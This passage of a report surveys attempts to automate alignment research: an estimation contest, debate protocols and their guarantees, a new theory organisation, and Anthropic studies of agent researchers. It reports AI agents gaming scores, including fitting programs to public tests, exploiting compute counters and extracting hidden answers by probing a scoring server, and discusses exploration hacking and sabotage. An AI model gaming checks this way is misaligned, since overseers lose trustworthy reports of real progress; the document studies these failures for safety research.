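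Another participant left almost all of the research, both ideas and experiments, to AI. During the warm-up, GPT-5.5 worked in a loop on third-order cumulant propagation, trying changes and measuring the score. When the score suddenly improved, the participant asked a different model to check the work. The check showed that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test cases, so the improvement would probably have disappeared on new networks. The participant banned such fitting and set up agents to look for it.

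In Phase 1, Claude Fable, which was directing a group of GPT agents, began generating its own test networks. The participant was not sure whether this was a harmless way to collect data or another attempt to game the score, and banned evaluating the program on those networks. In both cases, a person noticed odd behavior and made a rule about it.

By the end, the AI agents had closed 69 lines of research, each with a measurement. One rejected idea cut the variance of the estimate by 44% but introduced a systematic error, or bias. The agents had calculated how much squared bias a given reduction in variance could justify, and this idea exceeded that limit by a factor of about 2,000. Few people competing for a score would document so many failures, but these records can help other entrants avoid repeating them.

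Some of the verdicts depended on a faulty calculation. To separate bias from random error, the agents ran a method three times. Let *b* be its bias and σ² the variance of a single run. *M*₁ is the mean squared error of a single run, and *M*₃ is the squared error after averaging all three. On average,

$$M_1 = b^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad M_3 = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives σ² = (3/2)(*M*₁ − *M*₃), and therefore

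$$b^2 = \tfrac{3}{2}M_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}M_1.$$

Three of the summary programs reported *M*₃ itself as the squared bias. For a method with no bias and a variance of 3, *M*₁ is 3 and *M*₃ is 1, so these programs would report a squared bias of 1 instead of 0. At least one method failed its test for this reason, although the corrected calculation found no detectable bias. The raw measurements were right, and the participant published them next to the verdicts, so others can redo the calculation. Claude, which wrote this part of the account, advised readers not to trust any figure in the prose, including Claude's own, until they had derived it again from the data.

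The agents also carefully tested whether their method had an error floor. Another entrant had pointed out that a sampler's score does not depend on the number of samples, but this holds only if the sampler has no such floor. The agents ran their method, which was mostly a sampler by then, with 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 samples. Before running it with 32,768, they used these results to predict the error, both with and without a floor. The actual error was lower than every prediction and closest to the one without a floor. As the formula suggests, two versions of the method scored almost the same, about 27, although one used 3.7 times as much computation as the other.

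A score of 27 is much better than plain sampling, but about three times worse than the best documented entry. The participant had considered using the models to learn the underlying mathematics but decided it would not be worthwhile.

### Tighter rules for counting computation

Fitting a program to the public networks is fairly easy to counter. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a submission that used exactly the same number of operations on every hidden network but different numbers on the public ones, which was very unlikely by chance. AIcrowd replied that the final re-run would use entirely new networks, on which a program fitted to the public ones should do badly.

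Counting computation was harder. ARC had warned from the start that entrants could cheat the counter. In Phase 1, a program could do some of its work outside flopscope, and the grader measured that work by the time it took, a rough substitute for counting operations. Flopscope also undercounted the computation in some operations. The entrant mliston disclosed that one of their submissions, with a score of 8.6, had benefited from such an error, and did not select it for the final evaluation. The counting rules changed three times in three weeks, and hyojun_kwon's *Phase 1 write-up* cautions that scores from before and after a change are not comparable.

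When the phase ended, AIcrowd re-scored the entries, and two leading scores, about 0.01 and 0.15, disappeared from the board. No published technique could explain such accuracy, nor did the scores' removal.

Phase 2 therefore required every entry to do all its computation through flopscope. Automated checks examined each submission, AI agents helped review suspicious ones, and people decided the remaining cases. The counter still had faults, and AIcrowd planned to fix reported errors and re-score affected entries before teams chose their final submissions.

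ARC had stated the problem exactly, but the contest also needed a reliable way to measure computation, and getting one took months of repairs. A researcher who gives AI agents a score to improve can expect to make similar repairs, because agents that try thousands of changes are likely to find faults in the score even without looking for them.

### Wider networks in Phase 2

After Phase 1, ARC and AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Depth divided by width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. Wu and colleagues conjecture an error bound for the third-order method that scales with the cube of this ratio, so the bound became 512 times smaller.

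In a reply to *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a discussion of Pepper's method, jamesrahenry measured how shape affects a simple mechanistic method. The table gives this simple method's error divided by the error of sampling with the same amount of computation, so a figure below 1 means it is more accurate than sampling.

| Hidden layers | 256 wide | 1,024 wide |
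|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

The two methods performed about equally well at the Phase 1 size, but sampling had only enough compute for 512 runs. In the contest, a sampler could make about 6,500 runs before its multiplier began to rise, which helps explain why sampling did so much better there.

The change of shape had a large effect. In September, an entrant ranked about tenth described a third-order method that scored 0.54, while pure sampling scored about 120, roughly 200 times worse (504aldo, *Everything we tried*). ARC's example of covariance propagation scored 39. These results support ARC's view of wide networks, but they don't show that mechanistic methods are better in general, because the organisers had chosen the shape to help those methods.

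Claude wrote every line of this entry's code, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. ARC's published third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size, so the first task was to get the same result within the budget. The entry then halved its error with a shortcut for the fourth-order cumulants. The shortcut replaces most of a large table of numbers with the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer. Claude offered an explanation of why this works, which 504aldo labelled unvalidated.

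Another participant tested the shortcut and seemed to refute it. In their program, the covariances explained almost all of the variation in the fourth-order table at the first layer but only about 5% by the fifteenth, whereas 504aldo had reported a close match in the deeper layers. The two had measured different tables but used the same name for them. The exchange also revealed that the original post had confused covariances from before and after the nonlinear function, and 504aldo corrected the documentation. The shortcut was still useful, since removing it from the program nearly doubled the error. The score would not have exposed the confusion, because the names did not affect how the program ran.

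Publishing the code also made the leaderboard harder to interpret. One commenter counted 13 identical copies submitted from other accounts. Another participant changed a single setting in the copied code and improved the score by about 3.5%, enough to move up 14 places. The top teams achieved similar or better accuracy with much less computation, and 504aldo did not know how they did it.

### The prize for understanding

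A leaderboard rewards people for keeping such methods secret. According to the census, one entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public explanation. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* states that winners must release their code under an open-source licence, but code that nobody understands would add little to ARC's research.

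ARC addresses this with a separate prize for an algorithmic contribution. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the prize goes to the method that ARC thinks most improves understanding of the problem. ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods, and less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and "opaque LLM-optimized code". It does not object to AI-written code that people can decipher. Entrants must disclose how much of the code and explanation came from AI, and label any explanation they have not checked. ARC may skip an entry if it finds dubious claims without that label.

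This distrust is reasonable, because even the people who build a program can be wrong about why it works. Pepper's trained method was designed around an attention component, which lets the calculation for one neuron use information about the others. After about 90 numbered experiments, a test showed that deleting the component changed predictions only in the fifth significant figure. The component had used 61% of the computation, and the score would have been about 1.3 times better without it. An AI can run this kind of deletion test.

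It is harder to judge whether an idea will be useful beyond the contest. Team Puffi's cumulant-style method lost to plain sampling in Phase 1, but it borrowed a technique from cosmology that summarizes the fourth-order cumulants in a few numbers. On 32-layer networks, it had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method and 48% less than the fourth-order one, while using about 1/200 of the fourth-order method's compute. ARC plans to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, then look for the new mechanistic idea that improved most on known methods. For its larger programme, ARC also has to judge whether such an idea could work on trained networks, which the contest did not test.

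ARC thought a contest on trained networks would be too easy to game for now. Once entrants know how the networks are trained, they can generate many examples and fit a program that predicts the outputs without explaining them. Pepper fit such a program to 499,000 random networks and still did worse than plain sampling, but trained networks might have more regularities that such a program could use. A good score would then be weaker evidence that anyone had learned how to analyse a network.

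## Debate theory and Geoffrey Irving's organisation for automating alignment theory

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person, and the winner earns the reward. Geoffrey Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Research on debate assumes that an AI may lie whenever lying would earn it more reward, and the method's designers look for rules under which the honest side wins. ARC's contest, by contrast, used random networks, which nobody had trained to deceive.

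### Guarantees in the style of cryptography

Theorists define the aim of debate much as cryptographers define the security of a code. Suppose an attacker intercepts an encrypted message and knows that it is either "yes" or "no". Under a typical definition, the code is secure if no program that runs in a reasonable time can guess the message correctly noticeably more than half the time. The definition specifies what the attacker sees, how much computing power the attacker has and what counts as success, but not the method of attack, so a proof of security also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Such proofs usually depend on a stated assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard.

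RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, wants to apply this approach to AI safety in general. One of its founders, Shafi Goldwasser, co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Early cryptographers patched their codes each time someone broke them, until researchers defined security precisely and built methods that met the definition. RESI expects definitions and methods to develop together in AI safety too, since a new method may reveal the right concept and an impossibility proof may show that the problem needs restating. It plans to use AI agents to stress-test definitions and to write and check proofs.

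In debate, the adversary is a dishonest debater who may use any strategy, and the judge can answer only simple questions. Theorists have to prove that an honest debater beats every adversary. To make the problem exact, they replace the human judge with an "oracle", a function that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to each simple question.

### The 2018 theorem

An AI can convince a limited judge of some answers without an opponent. If it claims that a puzzle has a solution, it can show the solution. But a claim that White can force a win from a given position in a long board game has no short proof, because a full proof has to cover every reply Black could make. Two perfect players can settle the claim by playing on from that position, and the judge only has to follow one line of play to see who wins.

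Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, debate can settle any yes-or-no question in PSPACE while keeping the judge's work manageable. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the question), however long it takes.

The theorem depends on the debaters being perfect. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that the honest debater may need far more computation to work out which of the opponent's sub-claims are false than the opponent needed to produce them. Debaters with unlimited computing power can always do this, but real AI systems can't always.

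### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose, for example, that the judge can check only one division. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that 91 is prime and splits the claim into eight parts: 2 does not divide 91, 3 does not divide 91, and so on up to 9. Only the part about 7 is false.

Bob, the honest debater, can discover that Alice is lying without finding where the lie is. If 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal a factor.

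For 91, Bob can try all eight divisions. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, a computer can still do Fermat's test in moments, but finding a factor may be infeasible. Alice can't list all the possible factors either, but can halve the range about a thousand times, each time asking Bob which half contains a factor. Bob has to guess, and will almost certainly challenge a true statement. The judge checks it, finds it true and sides with Alice.

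An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Researchers discovered the problem through experiments. Irving told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes ran debates at OpenAI in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but then some debaters began to win with long, complicated arguments in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

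Irving adds that a mathematical model of this failure is easy to write down, but the experiments came first. Theorists working only from the 2018 theorem might have spent years improving debates between perfect players.

### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras made the first repair in 2024, with rules that work for debaters with limited computing power but only on a restricted class of problems. In 2025 they covered a broader class with prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each one is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. An estimator that suspects a hidden flaw can lower all the probabilities a little.

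This doesn't work for every argument. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be true, but exactly one is false and nobody knows which. Each step then has a 99.9% chance of being true even though the argument is unsound, so it is almost indistinguishable from a perfect argument when examined one step at a time.

The 2025 theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. Arguments with several independent pieces of evidence tend to be stable. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the prover's claims in equilibrium are correct most of the time under this assumption. In equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator answers with the best possible response.

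The theorem has other assumptions that might fail in practice. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, and an honest prover must be able to estimate probabilities accurately. Everyone must also know in advance which steps are unstable. AISI considers this last assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. For example, an AI might begin by spelling out what a vague question means, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows.

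### A stronger protocol

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Brown-Cohen and a fourth colleague published simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or picks one part for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining part.

Their example is a claim that people would accept if a majority of the papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice counts 66 in favour. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice has misjudged at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding a misjudged paper, without knowing which ones they are. If Alice counts only 50 in favour, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion,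 and Bob's chance might be as low as 1 in 50. The rules let Bob object that such an argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses.

In general, Bob gives each part *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>* of zero or more. If reversing Alice's answers to a set of parts would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses weights that meet this condition with the smallest possible total. This minimum total is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, and Alice loses at once if it exceeds a limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight.

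If Alice's conclusion is wrong, reversing all of Alice's false answers would correct it, so the false parts must have a total weight of at least 1. Therefore

$$P(\text{Bob picks a false part}) = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{false}} t_i}{\sum_i t_i} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three rounds, it is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch Alice with 95% probability. The judge checks one statement per debate, whereas checking every statement at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements if each claim had 99 parts.

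| Protocol | Debaters' computing power | Questions covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Unlimited | Everything in PSPACE | The honest side has a winning strategy |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Limited, with more for the estimator | Those with stable arguments | The prover is right on most questions, in equilibrium |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Limited | Those with stable arguments | Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question |

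The new guarantee is also stronger with respect to strategy. Under the 2025 theorem, some estimator can win against each dishonest prover, but its strategy may depend in a complicated way on the prover's. Under the new rules, following the honest procedure is best for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues argue that training is more stable and tractable when such a strategy exists.

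They also prove a limit on all rules of this kind. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker with an error rate of at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> answers from the judge, where *d* is the number of rounds. For a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and a 5% error rate, this is 58 answers. The new protocol needs about 190, and the gap doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The limit assumes that the checker can only ask the judge questions, so theorists who want a protocol to cover more questions can try to weaken that assumption. In an older branch of complexity theory, researchers obtained much stronger protocols by examining how a computation works internally, but nobody can examine human judgement that way.

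### Two problems from AISI's list

AISI lists ten open problems about debate protocols, and others on topics such as hidden backdoors and ARC's estimation of rare events. The problems vary greatly in how much of the work someone could delegate today.

One open problem is how large the estimator has to be in prover-estimator debate. The 2025 theorem gives a bound with factors for the number of rounds, the number of sub-claims, the stability and the tolerated error. AISI asks theorists to remove one of these factors or prove that it is necessary. An AI prover could start trying to remove one immediately, because the protocol, the definitions and the bound to beat are published. To prove that a factor is necessary, a theorist must first decide whether the claim covers only this protocol or every protocol with the same guarantee.

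The definition of stability is also a choice. AISI notes that the current one multiplies the prover's work by 2<sup>*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims, and asks whether there is a better definition. With 99 sub-claims, the factor is about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. An AI could calculate how much work the prover would have to do under any proposed definition, but people would still have to judge whether the definition fits the arguments they care about.

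Li and colleagues made progress here by changing the question. They showed that stability amounts to low fractional block sensitivity, then let Bob object to fragile arguments. Under their rules, an honest Alice's work grows in proportion to *q*. An AI given the narrower task of improving the 2025 bound might have returned a correct proof about a protocol that was about to become outdated. The paper's acknowledgements credit funders and mention no AI, though the researchers may still have used it. AI has proved famous conjectures in the same field, including Unique Games, so it can probably produce the proofs themselves.

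A second problem on the list is to define honesty. The debate theorems guarantee correct answers only when a suitable argument exists. For questions that no debate can settle, AISI wants a guarantee that the AI gives its real best guess. Under AISI's first attempt at a definition, an AI is honest if no small circuit can do much better than chance at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Intuitively, if a simple calculation could identify the errors, the AI could have identified them too.

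Once someone settles on this definition, a prover can try to show that debate achieves it under weaker assumptions about stability or computing power. But read literally, the definition would fail an AI that makes more mistakes on long questions, even if it never lied, because a small circuit can measure the length of a question. It would also pass a powerful AI that lied only where no small circuit could detect the lie. A theorist could revise the definition to let the AI state its confidence or to allow larger circuits, and an AI assistant could look for further counterexamples to each version. Most of the difficulty of this problem is in deciding which counterexamples matter, which is conceptual research.

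### From Sequent to Resolution

Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, co-founded Resolution, which aims to do this kind of theory with heavy use of AI. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that it launched in June as Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be renamed Resolution, because a friend had started a formal-verification company called Sequent about a month before theirs launched. The new name refers to a classic method of generating proofs in logic and a technique for simplifying awkward shapes in geometry.

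Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. The other founders are Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus.

Resolution's $160 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving consists of $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving, its only funder at first, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. By comparison, the UK government's Alignment Project, which Irving's former team ran, had about £27 million for some 60 projects in February 2026 (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Within its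 first couple of months, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 445*). It aims for 40 to 80 within two years.

Some of Resolution's funding will pay for AI models to do research and for computers to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it doesn't plan any large training runs. Jeremy Gillen, who announced its agent foundations team, had worried that Resolution's work on automation might also speed up AI capabilities. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen guesses that the organisation will only make the best use of existing models, but adds that joining doesn't mean endorsing everything else it does.

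### Irving's case for automating theory

Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory is "more automatable than empirics, at least potentially", because proofs can be checked. In his plan, people look for good definitions while AI does the lower-level work. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (Reed, 2026) lists that work as proposing conjectures, searching for counterexamples, running numerical experiments and verifying proofs.

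The plan depends on researchers being able to find good definitions fairly soon. Irving is hopeful because few people have looked for them. If alignment needed decades of deep mathematics, a faster prover would be little help. But if there is a simple, undiscovered way to model, say, an AI that combines fast calculation with a huge collection of rules of thumb, a talented newcomer might find it in six months or a year. Irving would also like a toy model of current training, in which an AI learns from human text, generates new data, trains on that data and repeats the process. A good model would reproduce odd effects that experimenters have seen, such as a preference for owls passing from one AI to another through lists of numbers. Theorists could then use it to compare training methods.

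Much of this mathematics will be informal at first. AI can write proofs in Lean, but Resolution lists doing informal mathematics at a high level as a near-term task, and it considers even a "pseudo-proof" worth hundreds of experiments. Informal AI proofs often contain errors, as OpenAI's October manuscripts showed, so they lose much of the advantage of automating theory. Resolution plans to have models from different companies check each other's work. It expects people and models to build something large gradually, as in everyday programming with AI, more than to run a model on a list of famous problems.

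Resolution says that models currently have much less research taste than the best human researchers. It therefore aims to hire people with good taste, put them in charge of large amounts of automated work and record their choices as training data for future models. Resolution compares this to giving a successful young professor a bigger laboratory. It is not confident that automation will work in time, even with AI systems that aren't scheming. Irving also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues on errors that reviewers miss.

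Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, partly because AI's skill at fuzzy tasks seems to lag behind its skill at checkable ones by months rather than years. If the lag is that small, theory will be unusually easy to automate only for a short time, and after that AI may be choosing definitions too. A short lead could still matter a great deal if only two or three years are left, but it supports starting at once more than it supports a long programme of theory.

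Irving hopes for more modest results than a proof that a superintelligence is safe. Theorists might show that one training method fails in a simple model and another succeeds, then test both in small experiments and give the evidence to AI companies. He would equally welcome proofs that a method can't work, because they could show companies which methods to drop or give governments a reason to slow down. Complexity theorists already celebrate such results, and Irving wants Resolution to do the same.

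### Idealised debaters and trained models

All of these theorems concern debaters that follow good strategies, which trained models might not do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a winning strategy can exist even if nobody can find it, and concludes that the theory of oversight should centre on learning. Resolution accepts this objection and considers debate useless if training can't reach the safe equilibria.

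Irving gives the example of a Go-playing program that trains against a weak opponent of fixed strength, learns moves that exploit that opponent's mistakes, and then loses badly to a strong player. Similarly, a debater that trains before a fallible judge might learn whatever persuades that judge. A company might not notice that its debater had become a better liar, whereas Go programmers notice the defeat and change the training.

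A debater could also interfere with its own training by withholding its best arguments so that training never rewards them, which AISI calls exploration hacking. The oracle that stands in for the judge is idealised too. If judges share a mistaken belief, Bob's random choice won't help, because they will give the same wrong verdict on every part that depends on it. AISI lists both problems and asks for protocols that provably overcome them.

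The best reply to the objection is a sketch of a safety case that Marie Buhl, Irving and colleagues published in 2025 and that AISI recommends to newcomers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the results. It rests on four claims. A debate theorem supports mainly the second, and much of the remaining support would have to come from experiments.

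| Claim | What theory can supply | What experiments would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has become good at debate | Rules that make honesty the best strategy | Training finds that strategy, and the AI does not hold back arguments |
| Being good at debate means being mostly honest | A theorem such as that of Li and colleagues | Judges are accurate on simple questions, and real arguments are stable |
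| The AI stays honest once in use | Conditions under which further training preserves honesty | Honesty does not decline on new tasks |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | A limit on how often errors occur | Occasional errors cannot add up to a disaster |

This reply is useful because it turns a vague doubt about idealised debaters into questions that people can investigate, though it doesn't show that any of the claims is true. For example, researchers could take real disputes about whether an AI's code is safe, split them into sub-claims and measure how sensitive the conclusions are to those sub-claims. If most conclusions depended on a long chain of steps that must all be right, the theorem of Li and colleagues would be of little use for code review, even if its proof is sound.

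Li and colleagues cite several studies that found some evidence that debate helps weaker AI judges check other models' work. They also describe a system for training mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But Irving says that when current models debate, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Experimenters therefore can't yet test whether honest debaters win in the long debates that a superintelligence could conduct.

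## Anthropic's automated researchers: empirical alignment work with a score

Debate is one way for a weak judge to oversee a stronger AI. Another, which requires no theorem, is to have a weak model train a strong one and measure how much the strong one learns. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of AI agents made far more progress on this problem than two of the researchers had. In August, some of the same researchers had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. These two studies are the strongest evidence so far that people can delegate empirical alignment research to AI even when there is no proof to check.

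### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the first study, the teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the student had four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The student was trained only on the teacher's labels, many of which were wrong. The teacher represents people, and the student represents a future AI whose work people can't fully judge.

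The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score if trained on the right answers} - \text{teacher's score}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as a student trained on the right answers. In an invented example, the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and a student trained on the right answers would pick it 80% of the time. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

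Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing results and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

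The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. They could start from the researchers' code. They could also check their score as often as they liked, so their best result was partly due to selection. Even so, much of the improvement came from the agents' own ideas. One method keeps only half of the teacher's labels, favouring those that agree with the labels of examples whose internal representations in the student are similar. This method alone reached 0.75, and Wen and colleagues believe people would probably not have thought of it.

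The agents' results also depended on how people directed them. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents with a fixed workflow had to rush into full experiments, whereas agents without one first ran small tests of the assumptions behind an idea.

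### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a similar coding task, agents ran the code against tests and read off the results. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were more often right.

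Other tricks exploited the scoring server. Training a network involves some randomness, so agents trained many copies and kept the luckiest. They could even extract the hidden answers. An agent would change its prediction on a single test question, leave the others alone and submit again. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. On a test of 1,000 questions with the invented 20-point gap above, one more right answer raises the PGR by

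$$\frac{1/1000}{0.8 - 0.6} = 0.005,$$

which is easy to see if the server reports enough decimal places. The agents saved this trick for the five questions on which they were least certain.

Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work, which was impractical. At looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. Testing on unfamiliar, often harder questions did not reliably expose the shortcuts either, because in mathematics and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on those questions. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task for the main run, because it was harder to game, and used the other two to test whether the winning methods transferred. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

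### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude

The agents' best method transferred to both other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding score was still about twice that of the best method the researchers had tuned. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

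Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and uses the student's initial preferences to correct the doubtful ones. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The larger model's initial preferences, at least as the researchers measured them, were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring these preferences, so the failure may be due more to this attempt than to the method. But this was the study's only test on a model that people use.

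The study therefore supports a narrower claim than a PGR of 0.97 suggests. Agents can search quickly for methods that work in a given setting, but people have to check whether they work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve without overfitting. Anthropic adds that it chose this problem for being unusually well suited to automation.

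### Ten failures in small models

The second study replaced the single score with a set of tests for each failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each team had up to 48 hours to reduce one failure in a small open model (two to seven billion parameters). Any training method had to run in about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, because any improvement might then have come from that model instead of the method.

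Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If a model's score on benchmark *i* was *b<sub>i</sub>* before training and *s<sub>i</sub>* afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, then training closed a share

$$c_i = \frac{s_i-b_i}{1-b_i}$$

of the gap to perfection. The overall score for *k* benchmarks was the geometric mean, (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>. This rewards methods that improve every benchmark. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that leaves any benchmark no better than before scores zero.

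The table shows how much of the gap the winning method closed for each failure.

| Failure | Behaviour tested | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that is in disguise | 67% |
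| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

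A model could become safer on these tests by becoming less useful, so each method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. These capability tests were too small to detect moderate damage. A method failed only if the trained model's margin of error lay entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the one for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the paper's first version, said in its abstract that the methods preserved general capability, but the revised abstract says "largely preserving".

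### One method against deception

The winning method on the deception task shows what the agents' work involved. The task used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that answers Canberra when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia. But it may go along with a false claim if the user offers a tip for a more welcome answer, or asks it to continue a document that gives the capital as Sydney. The agents had to make the model give the correct answer, which it already had available, despite such pressure.

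The agent's proposal started from a known technique, which is to record the model's answers to neutral questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. The agent pointed out a danger in this. A model trained only on examples where the added text is misleading might learn to ignore or contradict any added text, including reasonable instructions. It therefore built the training data as follows:

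1. Collect the model's own answers to several hundred ordinary prompts and simple factual questions.
2. Create false statements by shifting entries in short lists of facts, so that a country gets another country's capital.
3. Put a false statement in a passage and train the model to correct it briefly before giving its own answer.
4. Put the true statement in an identical passage and train the model to accept it and continue.
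5. Add examples with harmless formatting instructions, which the model should obey.

The passages in steps 3 and 4 differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model can't do well by contradicting everything. The final set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and training adjusted only a small part of the network.

Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method. The system then locked the text so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the result. Another copy of Claude read the code to check that it matched the paper and used no benchmark data. A separate program then scored the trained model. This method closed 82% of the gap on three deception benchmarks. The trained model also did better than the original on a fourth benchmark, which the agents didn't know about.

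Chen and colleagues publish the best human proposal for reducing deception alongside the agent's, and the two share a central idea. The human researcher also proposed training the model on its own honest answers and including cases where the pressure favoured the truth. The main difference was that the researcher concentrated on prompts where the model gave in, while the agent used the matched true and false passages. The agent's advantage seems to have come from refining a known idea, since its team tried more than 150 methods.

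### The comparison with experienced researchers

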